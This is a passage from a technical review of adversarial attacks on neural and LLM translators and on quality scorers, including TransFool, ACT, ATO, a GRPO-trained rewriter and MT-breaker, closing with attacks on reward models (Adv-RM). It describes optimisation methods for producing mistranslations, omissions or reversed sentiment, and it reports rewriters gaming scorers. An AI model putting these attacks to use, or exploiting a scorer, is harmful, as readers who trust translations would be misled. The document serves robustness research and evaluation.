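If the edited source has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, for example, the translation must lose more than 20% of its similarity to the reference.

The formula works with any similarity score, including human ratings. Since ratings are expensive, Michel and colleagues checked which automatic metric correlated best with them. The best was chrF, which measures how much two texts overlap in their character sequences. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.586 for French sentences and 0.497 for English ones, compared with 0.415 and 0.357 for BLEU. These correlations are moderate, so even chrF only roughly approximates human ratings.

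They then applied the formula to a HotFlip-style attack that replaced up to three words per sentence. On one French-to-English system, the unrestricted attack lowered the translation's chrF by 25.6%, the most of the three versions they tried. But it also changed the source by 25.7%, so the sum of source similarity and translation loss was almost exactly 1. Restricting each replacement to the ten nearest words in the system's embedding table gave a sum of 0.93. Swapping letters inside words gave 1.10, and was the only version to average above 1 on every system and language. The comparison somewhat favours letter swaps, because a misspelt word keeps most of its characters. With METEOR, another overlap metric, the nearest-word version preserved the source better than letter swaps in Czech and German.

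Ignoring the condition also does harm when developers train on adversarial edits to make a system more robust. Michel and colleagues trained a French-to-English system only on edited sentences, each paired with the translation of the original. Training on unrestricted edits lowered the system's chrF on normal text from 55.67 to 53.39, and letter-swap attacks damaged it slightly more than before. Training on letter swaps left chrF almost unchanged at 55.60 and reduced the damage from such attacks by a third. The unrestricted edits probably did more harm because they often left sentences paired with wrong translations.

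### A changed number and a lost negation

Facts are hard to score with the formula because a fact can depend on a single character. The table shows chrF for three invented examples, assuming the system's first translation matched the reference exactly. The bus sentence is "The bus leaves at 7." (German: "Der Bus fährt um 7 ab."), and the museum sentence is "The museum is not open today." (French: "Le musée n'est pas ouvert aujourd'hui.").

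| Edit to the source | New translation | Source similarity | Loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" becomes "9" | Correct, has "9" | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| "leaves" becomes "laeves" | Wrong, has "9" | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| "not" becomes "now" | Correct, "est maintenant ouvert" | 0.83 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

The formula gives the wrong verdict in all three cases. It counts the two correct translations as successful attacks, and it counts the attack as failed where a harmless typo led to a translation that would send the reader to the bus stop two hours late. The first sum exceeds 1 only because the digit is near the end of the English sentence but further from the end of the German one, so more of the overlapping strings contain it in German. In the museum example, changing one letter reverses the meaning in English, while reversing it in French takes several words.

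Human ratings would classify both changes correctly. On the six-point scale that Michel and colleagues used, two sentences score 2 if "some key information is different" and 4 if they mean the same but one is unnatural. Dividing these ratings by 5 gives similarities of 0.4 and 0.8, so the changed number scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which is not above 1, and the typo scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The definition is therefore sound, but it can't be applied to numbers and negations using character overlap. For those, someone has to compare the new translation with the new source.

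### What the attacker wants

Most attacks on translators aim for general degradation, which the literature calls an untargeted attack. Other aims need other tests of success.

An attacker may want a particular wrong word in the translation, as Wallace, Stern and Song did when they turned words into their antonyms. The attack succeeds if that word appears without a counterpart in the source. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) used projected gradient descent to attack models that turn one text into another, with a penalty to keep the number of changed words small. They concluded that such models resist attacks better than convolutional classifiers like those used for images.

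An attacker may also want the system to leave something out. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) searches for a single word that, placed between two sentences, makes the system translate the first and skip the second. The loss is low when the system, given the joined text, assigns a high probability to the translation of the first sentence alone. After each gradient step on the linking word's embedding, the search finds the 20 closest words in the vocabulary and uses the language model GPT-2 to choose the one that reads most naturally. The paper reports success in more than half of all cases.

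Under the formula of Michel and colleagues, every one of these successes would count as a failure, because the translation stays the same when it should have become longer. Sadrizadeh and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the new translation is within five token edits of the old one. This limit is loose for their shortest test sentence, which has three words, because a system could translate all three and stay within it. However, the BLEU score between the old and new translations was close to perfect, which suggests that this did not happen often.

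Finally, the attacker may want to change the class of the translation, for example from a positive review to a negative one. This comes closest to an attack on meaning, and its method responds to the weaknesses of attacks that only lower BLEU.

### TransFool

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, aimed for general degradation with edits that still read like normal English. Their search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

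$$L_{Adv} + 20\,L_{Sim} + 1.8\,L_{LM}$$

$L_{Adv}$ is the average log-probability that the translator gives to each token of the reference translation, given the correct earlier tokens. Lowering it makes the reference translation less likely. $L_{Sim}$ is the average distance between the old and new tokens at each position. The distance is zero where the token is unchanged, so this term favours changing only a few tokens. $L_{LM}$ is a fluency term from a language model, as in GBDA.

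The similarity term needs embeddings in which words with related meanings lie close together. A language model's embeddings do this better than a translation model's, but the attack has to change the translation model's input. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore replaced the embedding table of a small GPT-2-style model with a layer that converts the translation model's embeddings into the language model's. They trained the layer and the language model together on English text. The attacker can then differentiate all three losses with respect to the same vectors.

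The search then runs as follows:

1. Look up the translator's embedding of every token in the sentence.
2. Move all the embeddings a small step down the gradient.
3. Convert each moved vector to the language model's space and find the real token whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. Most positions get their original token back.
4. If this gives a sentence the search has not seen before, translate it and continue from its embeddings. Otherwise, keep the unrounded vectors.
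5. Return to step 2, unless the translation's BLEU has fallen to 40% of its original value or the search has run for 500 rounds.

Step 4 deals with the rounding problem from the toy model by letting small steps add up until at least one token changes. It also saves computation because the translator produces a full translation only for new sentences, an average of about 27 times per source sentence.

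The table shows how often each white-box attack succeeded, where success means reducing the translation's BLEU score to less than half its original value. Marian and mBART50 are open NMT systems. "Nearest words" is the restricted attack of Michel and colleagues, and the Seq2Sick figures come from a version adapted to degrade translations in general.

| Translation from English | System | TransFool | Nearest words | Seq2Sick |
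|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Marian | 69.4% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| French | mBART50 | 60.7% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| German | Marian | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| German | mBART50 | 62.9% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Chinese | Marian | 73.8% | 31.1% | 28.8% |
| Chinese | mBART50 | 57.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% |

TransFool changed between 8% and 14% of the tokens, fewer than either rival in every comparison. The language-model embeddings improved the quality of the edits but barely affected their success rate. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the translation model's embeddings instead, on Marian's English-to-French system, the success rate stayed at about 68% but similarity to the original sentence fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

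A halved BLEU score alone does not satisfy the criterion of Michel and colleagues, which also depends on how much the source changed. Suppose a perfectly faithful translator changes one token for each edited source token. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, so one new word breaks several matches. If 14% of the tokens were changed at random, BLEU would fall by roughly 31% with no translation errors. TransFool reduced BLEU by an average of 57% on Marian's English-to-French system, so on this rough estimate, about half of the fall is due to translation errors.

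The *TransFool* study also measured similarity with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human judgements. The average score was 0.66 between the original and edited English sentences and 0.49 between their French translations. These scores also suggest that the translations changed more than the sources did, although it is uncertain whether the scale means the same in both languages.

In one published example, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about the most eager state in a driving experiment. The French translation correctly named Quebec but left out that it was the most eager. Sadrizadeh and colleagues regard a changed name as a small edit because a good system should translate the new sentence just as well. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not require the edit to preserve the sentence's meaning. Comparing the new translation with the translation of the original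 sentence penalises the system for correctly writing "Quebec".

The most convincing evidence comes from annotators who read both English and French. They saw English sentences whose edits had fooled the system, each with either the system's French translation or the old reference, which translates the unedited sentence. They rated the old reference as the better translation, which means the system failed badly, since its translation was less accurate than one of a different sentence. However, the sample was only 90 sentences with two annotators each, and the annotators agreed only moderately about the references. In a separate survey, the edited sentences scored 67.8 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, which under the survey's guidelines means roughly equivalent with some differences in detail.

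Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, obtained slightly higher success rates with the Gumbel-softmax method that GBDA uses. They draw 100 sentences from the optimised distribution and keep the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU score. This succeeded on 72% to 73% of sentences with Marian and 65% to 66% with mBART50. Rounding does less damage here than when GBDA was used to force exact strings, because a very large number of different bad translations count as success. An attack again succeeds if it halves the BLEU score, so these figures have the same weakness as TransFool's.

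### Changing the class of the translation

A translation can lose half its BLEU score through harmless rewording and still keep most of it when its meaning is reversed. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) therefore sets a stricter aim than lowering BLEU. Its attack, ACT, tries to preserve the meaning of an English text while making a classifier put the translation in a different class, such as negative instead of positive.

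ACT is a black-box method that uses only the translations and the classifier's scores, not gradients. The study includes white-box attacks only for comparison. ACT adapts TextFooler and BAE, two existing word-replacement attacks on classifiers. TextFooler takes replacements from a word's neighbours in an embedding space, and BAE takes them from a model that fills in blanks. ACT first deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect both the classifier and the translation. It then tries replacements for these words until the classifier's raw score for some other class exceeds its score for the original class by more than 2 and BLEU between the old and new translations is below 40.

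The attack still uses BLEU, because without it the search could find a correct translation that merely confuses the classifier. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required only a changed label, the old and new translations were still fairly similar, with a BLEU score of 58. Adding the BLEU condition lowered the score to 30 and raised the success rate from 28% to 40%, as measured by a second classifier that the search had not used.

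The table gives that success rate for Marian's English-to-French system on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and on news items classified into four topics.

| Attack | Access | SST-2 | MR | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with TextFooler | Black-box | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| ACT with BAE | Black-box | 38.1% | 31.6% | 7.6% |
| TransFool | White-box | 10.2% | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| Nearest words | White-box | 9.0% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
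| Seq2Sick | White-box | 2.1% | 3.8% | Not reported |

The table shows that degrading a translation in general rarely reverses the sentiment of a review. TransFool halves BLEU on most sentences but changes the sentiment of about one film review in ten. The white-box attacks were not designed to change the sentiment class, so the table does not show that gradients are useless for doing so.

The figures for ACT are probably too high as well. In one example, the attack replaced "entertaining" with "goofy" in a positive review, and the French translation called the film disgusting. That is a clear mistranslation, though "goofy" is also fainter praise than "entertaining". An English classifier put only 72% of the edited SST-2 reviews in the same class as the originals. For the rest, a correct translation might well have changed class too. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the English class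 to stay the same, the attack's success rate fell from 40.2% to 33.9%.

They also asked French speakers to judge the sentiment of 80 translations from successful attacks, and report 71.3% agreement with "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)". Taken literally, this would mean that most translations kept their original sentiment and that the attack fooled the classifier. They conclude the opposite, so the figure probably refers to the labels that the classifier predicted. In that case, the classifier was still wrong about more than a quarter of the successes. If 71.3% of the 33.9% were real reversals, the translator itself reversed the sentiment of about 24% of reviews. This is only an estimate, but it is a serious failure rate for a system whose users may not be able to read the original.

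### Whether translation models "stand strong"

In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same kinds of system, Marian and mBART50. They found that translations changed roughly in proportion to changes in the source. Their gradient attack resembles HotFlip, with rules that protect punctuation and common function words and allow only one replacement per position. Another attack, BLEUER, trains extra layers to predict BLEU from the encoder's output, then follows the gradient of that prediction. The simplest attack makes random typos and swaps letters or words.

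They measured the similarity between the original and edited source texts, then subtracted the similarity between their translations. A gap of zero means that the source and the translation changed equally. Because they compared the new translation with the system's own earlier one, a gap of 0.13 corresponds to a sum of 1.13 in the formula of Michel and colleagues. The table shows the gaps for each attack's best settings. Paraphrase similarity and BERTScore compare vectors that a neural network computes from the texts, while the other metrics count shared words or characters.

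| Metric | Gradient | BLEUER | Random typos and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

All three attacks meet the criterion by the overlap metrics, so the claim that models withstand attacks depends on the neural metrics. Of these, BERTScore is weak evidence because it barely distinguishes good edits from bad ones. In the *TransFool* study, it gave TransFool's edits a similarity of 0.95 and Seq2Sick's 0.94, while a sentence encoder gave them 0.85 and 0.75. Paraphrase similarity is more informative, and its gap of zero supports Burnyshev and colleagues' claim for their own gradient attack.

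Random typos did more damage than gradient-based attacks on nearly every metric. Letter swaps succeeded in 2019 for the same reason, because unfamiliar spellings break words into tokens that rarely appeared together in the system's training data. Such edits are easy to spot, though. In one published example, the attack scrambled seven of the eight words, and the output was little more than a copy of the garbled English.

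The two 2023 studies mostly measure different things. TransFool's 69% is the share of sentences that crossed a BLEU threshold, without subtracting for changes to the source. Burnyshev and colleagues report an average gap after that subtraction. A system can therefore have a high failure rate but a small gap. The studies also tested different attacks. Burnyshev and colleagues did not try TransFool, and their gradient attack is more like the nearest-word attack, which succeeded about half as often as TransFool.

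The results still differ in how well the translations preserved meaning. TransFool's edits produced a gap of 0.17 in BLEURT, and bilingual readers confirmed that the translations were poor, whereas the simpler gradient attack produced no gap in paraphrase similarity. TransFool's stronger search is the most plausible explanation, but the studies also used different metrics and target languages. The evidence suggests that these translators resisted simple gradient attacks well, but it does not support the same conclusion for TransFool or ACT.

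### From NMT systems to LLM translators

Marian and mBART50 date from 2018 and 2020, and many users now translate with general language models instead. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes such models as state of the art in translation, and tests their robustness using typos and other errors in the prompt rather than an optimised attack. A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no white-box attack on the text input of an LLM translator, though one may exist. In related recent work, *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite sentences so that they are hard to translate, and Kalikman and colleagues follow the gradients of a scorer rather than those of a translator.

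The closest recent test of a translation model uses speech. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds optimised noise to a recording so that Seamless, a multilingual speech translator, produces a meaning the attacker chose. Optimising the noise for several output languages at once made the attack work better in languages left out of the optimisation. Newer translation models are therefore still vulnerable to optimised attacks, but audio is easier to attack than text because, like an image, it can be changed by tiny amounts.

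The same attacks are mathematically possible on an LLM translator. An attacker with the model's weights can compute $L_{Adv}$ as before and use it in GCG. TransFool might become simpler, since the translator is itself a language model and could supply the fluency term without a second network. Success would be harder to measure, because an LLM may refuse to translate or add comments around the translation, and either would lower an automatic score even if nothing was mistranslated. The success rates for Marian and mBART50 are therefore poor predictions for current LLM translators and could be too high or too low.

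## Edits optimised against an automatic scorer

An attacker who cannot compute a translator's gradients can search for source sentences that a scorer rates poorly. One scorer can substitute for many translators, and it often takes less compute to run than they do. But some low scores will be wrong, and the search will find these errors as readily as it finds bad translations.

If $q$ is the real quality of a translation and $e$ the scorer's error, the score is $s = q + e$. An edit then changes the score by

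$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta e$$

and a search that minimises $s$ gains equally from either term. Suppose an edit lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.60. Perhaps it replaced "heron" with "crane", and the German translation now has a machine (*Kran*) standing in the pond instead of a bird (*Kranich*). In that case the translator made an error. Or perhaps the edit joined two sentences with a comma, and the translation is still correct, but the scorer has learned to expect bad translations of long sentences. That edit only fools the scorer. The score fell by 0.20 both times.

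Picking the edit with the lowest score exaggerates the damage, even when the scorer's errors are random. If a translator handles eleven versions of a sentence equally well, and the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, the lowest of the eleven scores will be about 8 points too low on average. The attacker seems to have made the translation about 8 points worse, although its quality is the same.

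### Sentinel and CometKiwi

Sentinel takes only the source sentence as input. The version that Kalikman and colleagues use, Sentinel-src-25, is an XLM-RoBERTa-large model trained on human ratings of translations to output a number. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this training for a similar scorer. If two systems translate the same sentence and human raters give the translations 76 and 98, the scorer is trained to output 87 for that sentence. A low Sentinel score therefore predicts that a sentence will be translated badly, and it would be the same whether the actual translation turned out perfect or terrible.

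CometKiwi scores a candidate translation against its source sentence, without a reference translation. The attacker therefore has to translate a sentence before measuring how difficult it is. An edit can lower the score by causing a mistranslation, but CometKiwi can also score a correct translation inaccurately, especially when the source sentence is unusual.

The two scorers also differ in how easily an attacker can use their gradients. Sentinel's gradient passes directly back to the source tokens. CometKiwi's gradient with respect to the source does not capture how an edit changes the translation, because the translation consists of discrete tokens, which ordinary gradients cannot pass through. Kalikman and colleagues suggest connecting a differentiable translation model to a quality scorer, but they optimise only against Sentinel.

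### Following Sentinel's gradient

Kalikman and colleagues wanted harder test sentences because the best translation systems now get nearly identical scores on standard benchmarks. Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them, as GCG does. Unlike GCG, which adds a suffix, ATO edits a whole sentence taken from real text. The search therefore starts with a fluent sentence and only has to keep it fluent.

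The search keeps a beam of about 50 edited texts and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every text in the beam.
2. Shortlist the 200 combinations of position and token with the largest gradients. Leave out punctuation and any position that changed in the last two rounds.
3. Draw 64 swaps for each text, favouring positions with large gradients.
4. Compute the true loss of all the resulting texts, about 3,200 in total.
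5. Keep the 50 texts with the lowest loss and add 15 others at random, so that the beam does not fill up with near-copies.

The loss has three terms:

$$L(t) = D(t) + 20\,L_{CoLA}(t) + 50\,L_{cos}(t)$$

$D$ is Sentinel's score. $L_{CoLA}$ is the negative log-probability that a grammar classifier gives to the label "acceptable". $L_{cos}$ measures how far a text's internal vector is from the beam's average, which stops the beam from splitting into unrelated groups. Sentinel and the classifier share a base model and a vocabulary, so their gradients can be added.

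The grammar term has a large weight. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss by 0.22. The finished edits of one variant, ATO-Direct, lowered Sentinel's average score by only slightly more, 0.27.

ATO-Direct replaces only whole words, typically one to three of them. It draws replacements only from English words that are a single token, and does not change words that the tokenizer splits. From all the texts it tested, it then picks the one with the lowest perplexity under Qwen 2.5 72B. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

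ATO-TwoPhase first searches over a larger vocabulary that includes word fragments, and may change any position except punctuation. It then passes the text with the lowest Sentinel score, which is usually nonsense, to a second search that runs for 40 rounds with Qwen's perplexity as its only loss. Nothing in the second search keeps the Sentinel score low, but the finished texts still average 0.00 on Sentinel, compared with 0.29 for the originals.

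One published example began with the sentence "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned it into unrelated words and fragments, and the second turned those into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The published difficulty estimate rose from 53% to 71%, though the new sentence does not look hard to translate. It has also lost the original meaning. That is acceptable for a benchmark, where raters compare the translation with the edited sentence, but the criterion of Michel and colleagues was designed for edits that preserve meaning.

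### What happened to the translations

Kalikman and colleagues translated the edited texts from English into five languages and compared them with two simpler kinds of edit, a paraphrase and a version with two words replaced by an LLM to make the text harder. Each automatic score below is an average over 200 texts and three translation systems. The human ratings use a scale from 1 to 5 and cover 25 texts, and the ratings of translations are for NLLB only.

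| Text | Sentinel | xCOMET | Perplexity | Grammar (human) | Translation (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.93 | 69 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.88 | 62 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by an LLM | 0.18 | 0.86 | 119 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.02 | 0.86 | 225 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.00 | 0.82 | 69 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

ATO clearly succeeded against Sentinel, but much of that success did not carry over to xCOMET. ATO-Direct scores 0.16 lower on Sentinel than the LLM's replacements do, but the two have the same xCOMET score and only slightly different MetricX scores.

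The human ratings favour ATO more, but they also cast doubt on xCOMET. NLLB's translations average about 0.77 on xCOMET for both the LLM's replacements and ATO-TwoPhase, compared with 0.90 for the originals. Human raters gave the translations of the LLM's versions 3.9, no worse than those of the originals, and the ATO-TwoPhase translations 3.4. The averages cover different numbers of texts, but they suggest that xCOMET scores can fall a long way on altered text without readers noticing any loss in quality.

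The human evidence for ATO itself is thin. The average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.4, but the 95% confidence intervals, each about ±0.3, overlap. Raters judged versions of the same 25 texts, so a text-by-text comparison might be more conclusive, but Kalikman and colleagues report only averages. They collected no human ratings of translations by Gemini or the other LLM translators.

Perplexity is a clearer example of a misleading score. ATO-TwoPhase optimises perplexity directly in its second phase, and by this measure its texts are as fluent as the originals. However, their grammar score from human raters fell from 4.0 to 2.4. ATO-TwoPhase also scores far better than ATO-Direct on perplexity, but the raters found ATO-Direct's texts more grammatical.

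Some of NLLB's errors are real. In one case, it left out a sentence that it had translated correctly before the edit. Others are harder to judge because the edited source makes little sense. ATO-Direct changed a customer-service message to say "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB translated "cable" with the Czech word for "telegram". Kalikman and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the source, but it is unclear what a good translation would be.

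The random edits described earlier lowered NLLB's xCOMET scores more than ATO did, which makes it harder to credit the gradient with the damage. They replaced two words or word fragments per sentence, so they were similar in size to ATO-Direct's edits. With Gemini-3-Flash as the translator, random swaps of common words led to an average MetricX error of 4.45, compared with 4.43 for ATO-TwoPhase, on a scale where 25 is worst. Kalikman and colleagues report neither Sentinel scores nor human ratings for the random edits, so it is unclear how much the gradient adds.

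### A rewriter trained on translation scores

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* compares training on Sentinel with training on scores given to actual translations. The method fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to rewrite English sentences. Training uses gradients only to update the rewriter's weights. The scorer and the translator supply only a number, so it does not matter that the translation is discrete.

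For each sentence, the model writes several versions and each receives a reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each reward with the average for that group, then makes the better versions more likely. The main reward for turning a sentence $x$ into $y$ is

$$r = \text{clip}\big(5\,(QE(x) - QE(y)),\ -2,\ 2\big)$$

where $QE$ is the score from Sentinel or CometKiwi, and "clip" limits the result to between −2 and 2. Lowering CometKiwi from 0.63 to 0.48 therefore earns 0.75. Smaller rewards encourage correct grammar, similar length and similar meaning.

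The experimenters trained four rewriters and evaluated each on all the measures. They trained one with Sentinel, one with CometKiwi scores for NLLB's Italian translations, one with CometKiwi scores for a smaller Helsinki system's Italian translations, and one with the average of the two CometKiwi scores. Lower scores mean harder text, and "COMET" here refers to CometKiwi.

| Rewriter | Sentinel | NLLB, COMET | Helsinki, COMET | Average COMET |
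|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | −1.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama without fine-tuning | −1.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trained on NLLB | −1.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Trained on Helsinki | −1.91 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Trained on both | −1.95 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The rewriter trained on Sentinel lowered Sentinel scores but slightly raised the translations' CometKiwi scores. The rewriters trained on CometKiwi scores, however, lowered Sentinel scores almost as much as the one trained on Sentinel did.

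The Sentinel rewriter seems to have failed because it tended to join several sentences into one very long one, which raised a readability index from 3.5 to 21.6 (higher means harder to read). Sentinel apparently rates such sentences as difficult, but the two translators handled them adequately. Nobody collected human ratings for these rewrites, so the conclusion that they raised Sentinel's difficulty estimate without being harder to translate depends on CometKiwi's scores being accurate.

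The study may also have used the wrong version of Sentinel. Its list of models gives the version as "sentinel-ref-mqm", whereas Kalikman and colleagues used Sentinel-src-25. The name "sentinel-ref-mqm" suggests a version built for reference translations. If so, the failure may be due more to the choice of version than to a weakness in predicting difficulty from the source alone. Because the versions differ, the Sentinel scores in the two studies are not comparable.

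The rewriter trained on NLLB did as well against Helsinki as the one trained on Helsinki. The two translators could share weaknesses. But CometKiwi scored both, so the rewriters could also have learned to exploit it.

Human ratings help to decide between these explanations. Ten native German speakers rated NLLB's German translations of 50 source texts and their rewrites on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 56.5 for the originals, 57.6 for rewrites by the model without fine-tuning and 41.3 for rewrites by the model trained on both translators. That model had trained only on Italian translations, so its rewrites made NLLB err in a language not used in the optimisation, as judged independently of CometKiwi. The raters did not assess Helsinki's translations.

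The rewrites were rated slightly less natural (60.0 compared with 67.1) and slightly less grammatical (67.1 compared with 69.8). Both drops are smaller than the 15-point loss in translation quality. Among the trained model's rewrites, the less natural ones did not have significantly worse translations, although 50 texts are too few to rule out a weak link. The human test used source texts from the training benchmark, WMT25. On WMT24, which the rewriter had not seen, average COMET still fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

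With further training, the rewriter had by step 3,000 turned a sentence about Guinness into the word "high-five" repeated many times. The sentence's average COMET score had fallen by about 0.3, which added roughly 1.5 to the reward, more than the 0.8 penalty for failing the check for similar meaning. But Sentinel's score had risen almost to its original level. The experimenters chose step 2,000 for their evaluation because the texts were still varied and readable, so their success depends partly on stopping training early.

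### An LLM that sees each translation

MT-breaker, a method by Zouhar and colleagues, needs no gradients or training. An LLM receives a sentence and its machine translation, then changes the sentence to make it harder to translate. After ten rounds, the method keeps the version whose translation has the lowest average quality score from MetricX and an LLM rater. The procedure imitates human experts, who said they look for a small error and then adjust the input to make the error worse.

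The table shows the average quality score when MT-breaker starts from existing sentences. Each row is a set of texts optimised against one translator or against four at once, and each column is the translator that then translated them. The optimisation did not use o4-mini.

| Optimised against | Google Translate | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 85.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
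| Google Translate | 67.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74.8 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| All four | 70.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 85.2 |

Texts optimised against Gemini 2.5 lowered its score by 12 points and the other translators' scores by 6 to 11 points, so a large part of the effect transferred, at least as measured by the scorers. Some of Gemini's extra drop probably comes from selection, because MT-breaker keeps the version of each text with the lowest score for Gemini's translation. Zouhar and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain another result. When the LLM wrote its own starting texts, the lowest score was not as low if the LLM was shown the scores, which they attribute to the scores varying less between rounds.

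Optimising against all four translators worked well on those four, but the figures offer little support for Zouhar and colleagues' argument that this version finds a more general kind of difficulty. They base the argument on its also lowering o4-mini's score. On o4-mini, texts optimised against all four scored 85.2, while those optimised against Gemini 2.0 alone scored 84.8. When the LLM wrote its own starting texts, the all-four version scored 76.5, almost exactly the average for the four single-translator versions.

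Difficulty also transferred between languages. Texts optimised to be hard to translate into Czech lowered the score by 17 points for Czech, 9 for Polish and 6 to 8 for German, Chinese and Vietnamese. Polish is the closest relative of Czech among these languages, which fits the idea that the difficulty comes partly from the source text and partly from the language pair.

The attack had a much smaller effect on professional raters' scores than on the automatic ones. For Czech and German texts optimised against Gemini 2.5, the LLM scorer's average fell from 91.8 to 73.9 and MetricX from 87.8 to 78.1, while the raters' overall score fell from 68.0 to 65.3. A separate human score based on error counts fell further, from 93.8 to 86.8. A point may not mean the same on each scale, but the attack clearly looked more damaging on the LLM scorer than in the raters' overall scores.

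Zouhar and colleagues also asked professional translators to translate the same texts. The overall rating of the human translations fell from 69.4 to 67.2, about as much as the rating of Gemini's. This suggests that, besides causing translation errors or fooling the scorer, an edit can make the text harder for everyone to translate. The evidence is stronger for the version that started without existing text, where the human translators left 28.5% of the texts untranslated, including 53% of the German assignments. The low scores that an automatic scorer gives in such cases are not evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

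### How strongly metrics react to small changes

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much metrics over-penalise edited translations. They left the source sentences unchanged and applied four black-box attacks, which replace, insert or delete words or characters, to German-to-English output from three years of a translation competition. They kept edits that lowered BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation and raised perplexity by no more than 10. They then compared the metrics' scores for a sample of these edits with human ratings.

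In one example from Huang and Baldwin, replacing "a large pot" with "a large casserole" lowered COMET by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by 1.0. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and attack, the metric fell significantly more than the human ratings did. Selection probably accounts for part of the difference, because Huang and Baldwin kept only edits that produced a large drop in the metric. But any search against a scorer selects in the same way, so their figures are a reasonable guide to what such searches find.

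Edits also reduced the metrics' agreement with humans, most of all on the high-quality translations from 2022. Two of the word-level attacks lowered COMET's correlation by more than 0.4 on those translations. COMET had been trained on ratings from earlier years, which may explain why it handled them poorly.

Huang and Baldwin point out that an automatic check for whether an edit has changed the meaning is itself much like a translation metric. If the check detects no change and the metric detects a large one, either could be wrong. BERTScore's own ratings were sometimes inconsistent, placing an edited translation close to the original translation but clearly further than the original from the reference. In these cases BERTScore must be wrong, even without a human rating to compare it with, but they were rare, making up at most about 6% of sentences for any attack and year.

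### Reward models and LLM judges

Scorers of chatbot replies have the same weakness. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad replies that a reward model likes. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the other one, a reply earns

$$R_{adv} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

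$T$ is the average score for ordinary replies to the same prompt, and $C$ is a constant chosen so that a reply that fails this test always scores lower than one that passes. The best reply gets an above-average score from the attacked model and a very low score from the other model. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the low score from $R_2$ matters far more than any further increase in $R_1$.

The method exposed different flaws in each of three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to replies without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on Skywork transferred weakly and that attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models.

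The formula explains at least part of this. Attacks on Skywork and the 340B model used the 70B model for $R_2$, so training rewarded replies that failed to transfer to the 70B model. Attacks on the 70B model used an in-house reward model for $R_2$, which rules out transfer to the 340B model less directly, but those attacks didn't transfer to the 340B model either.

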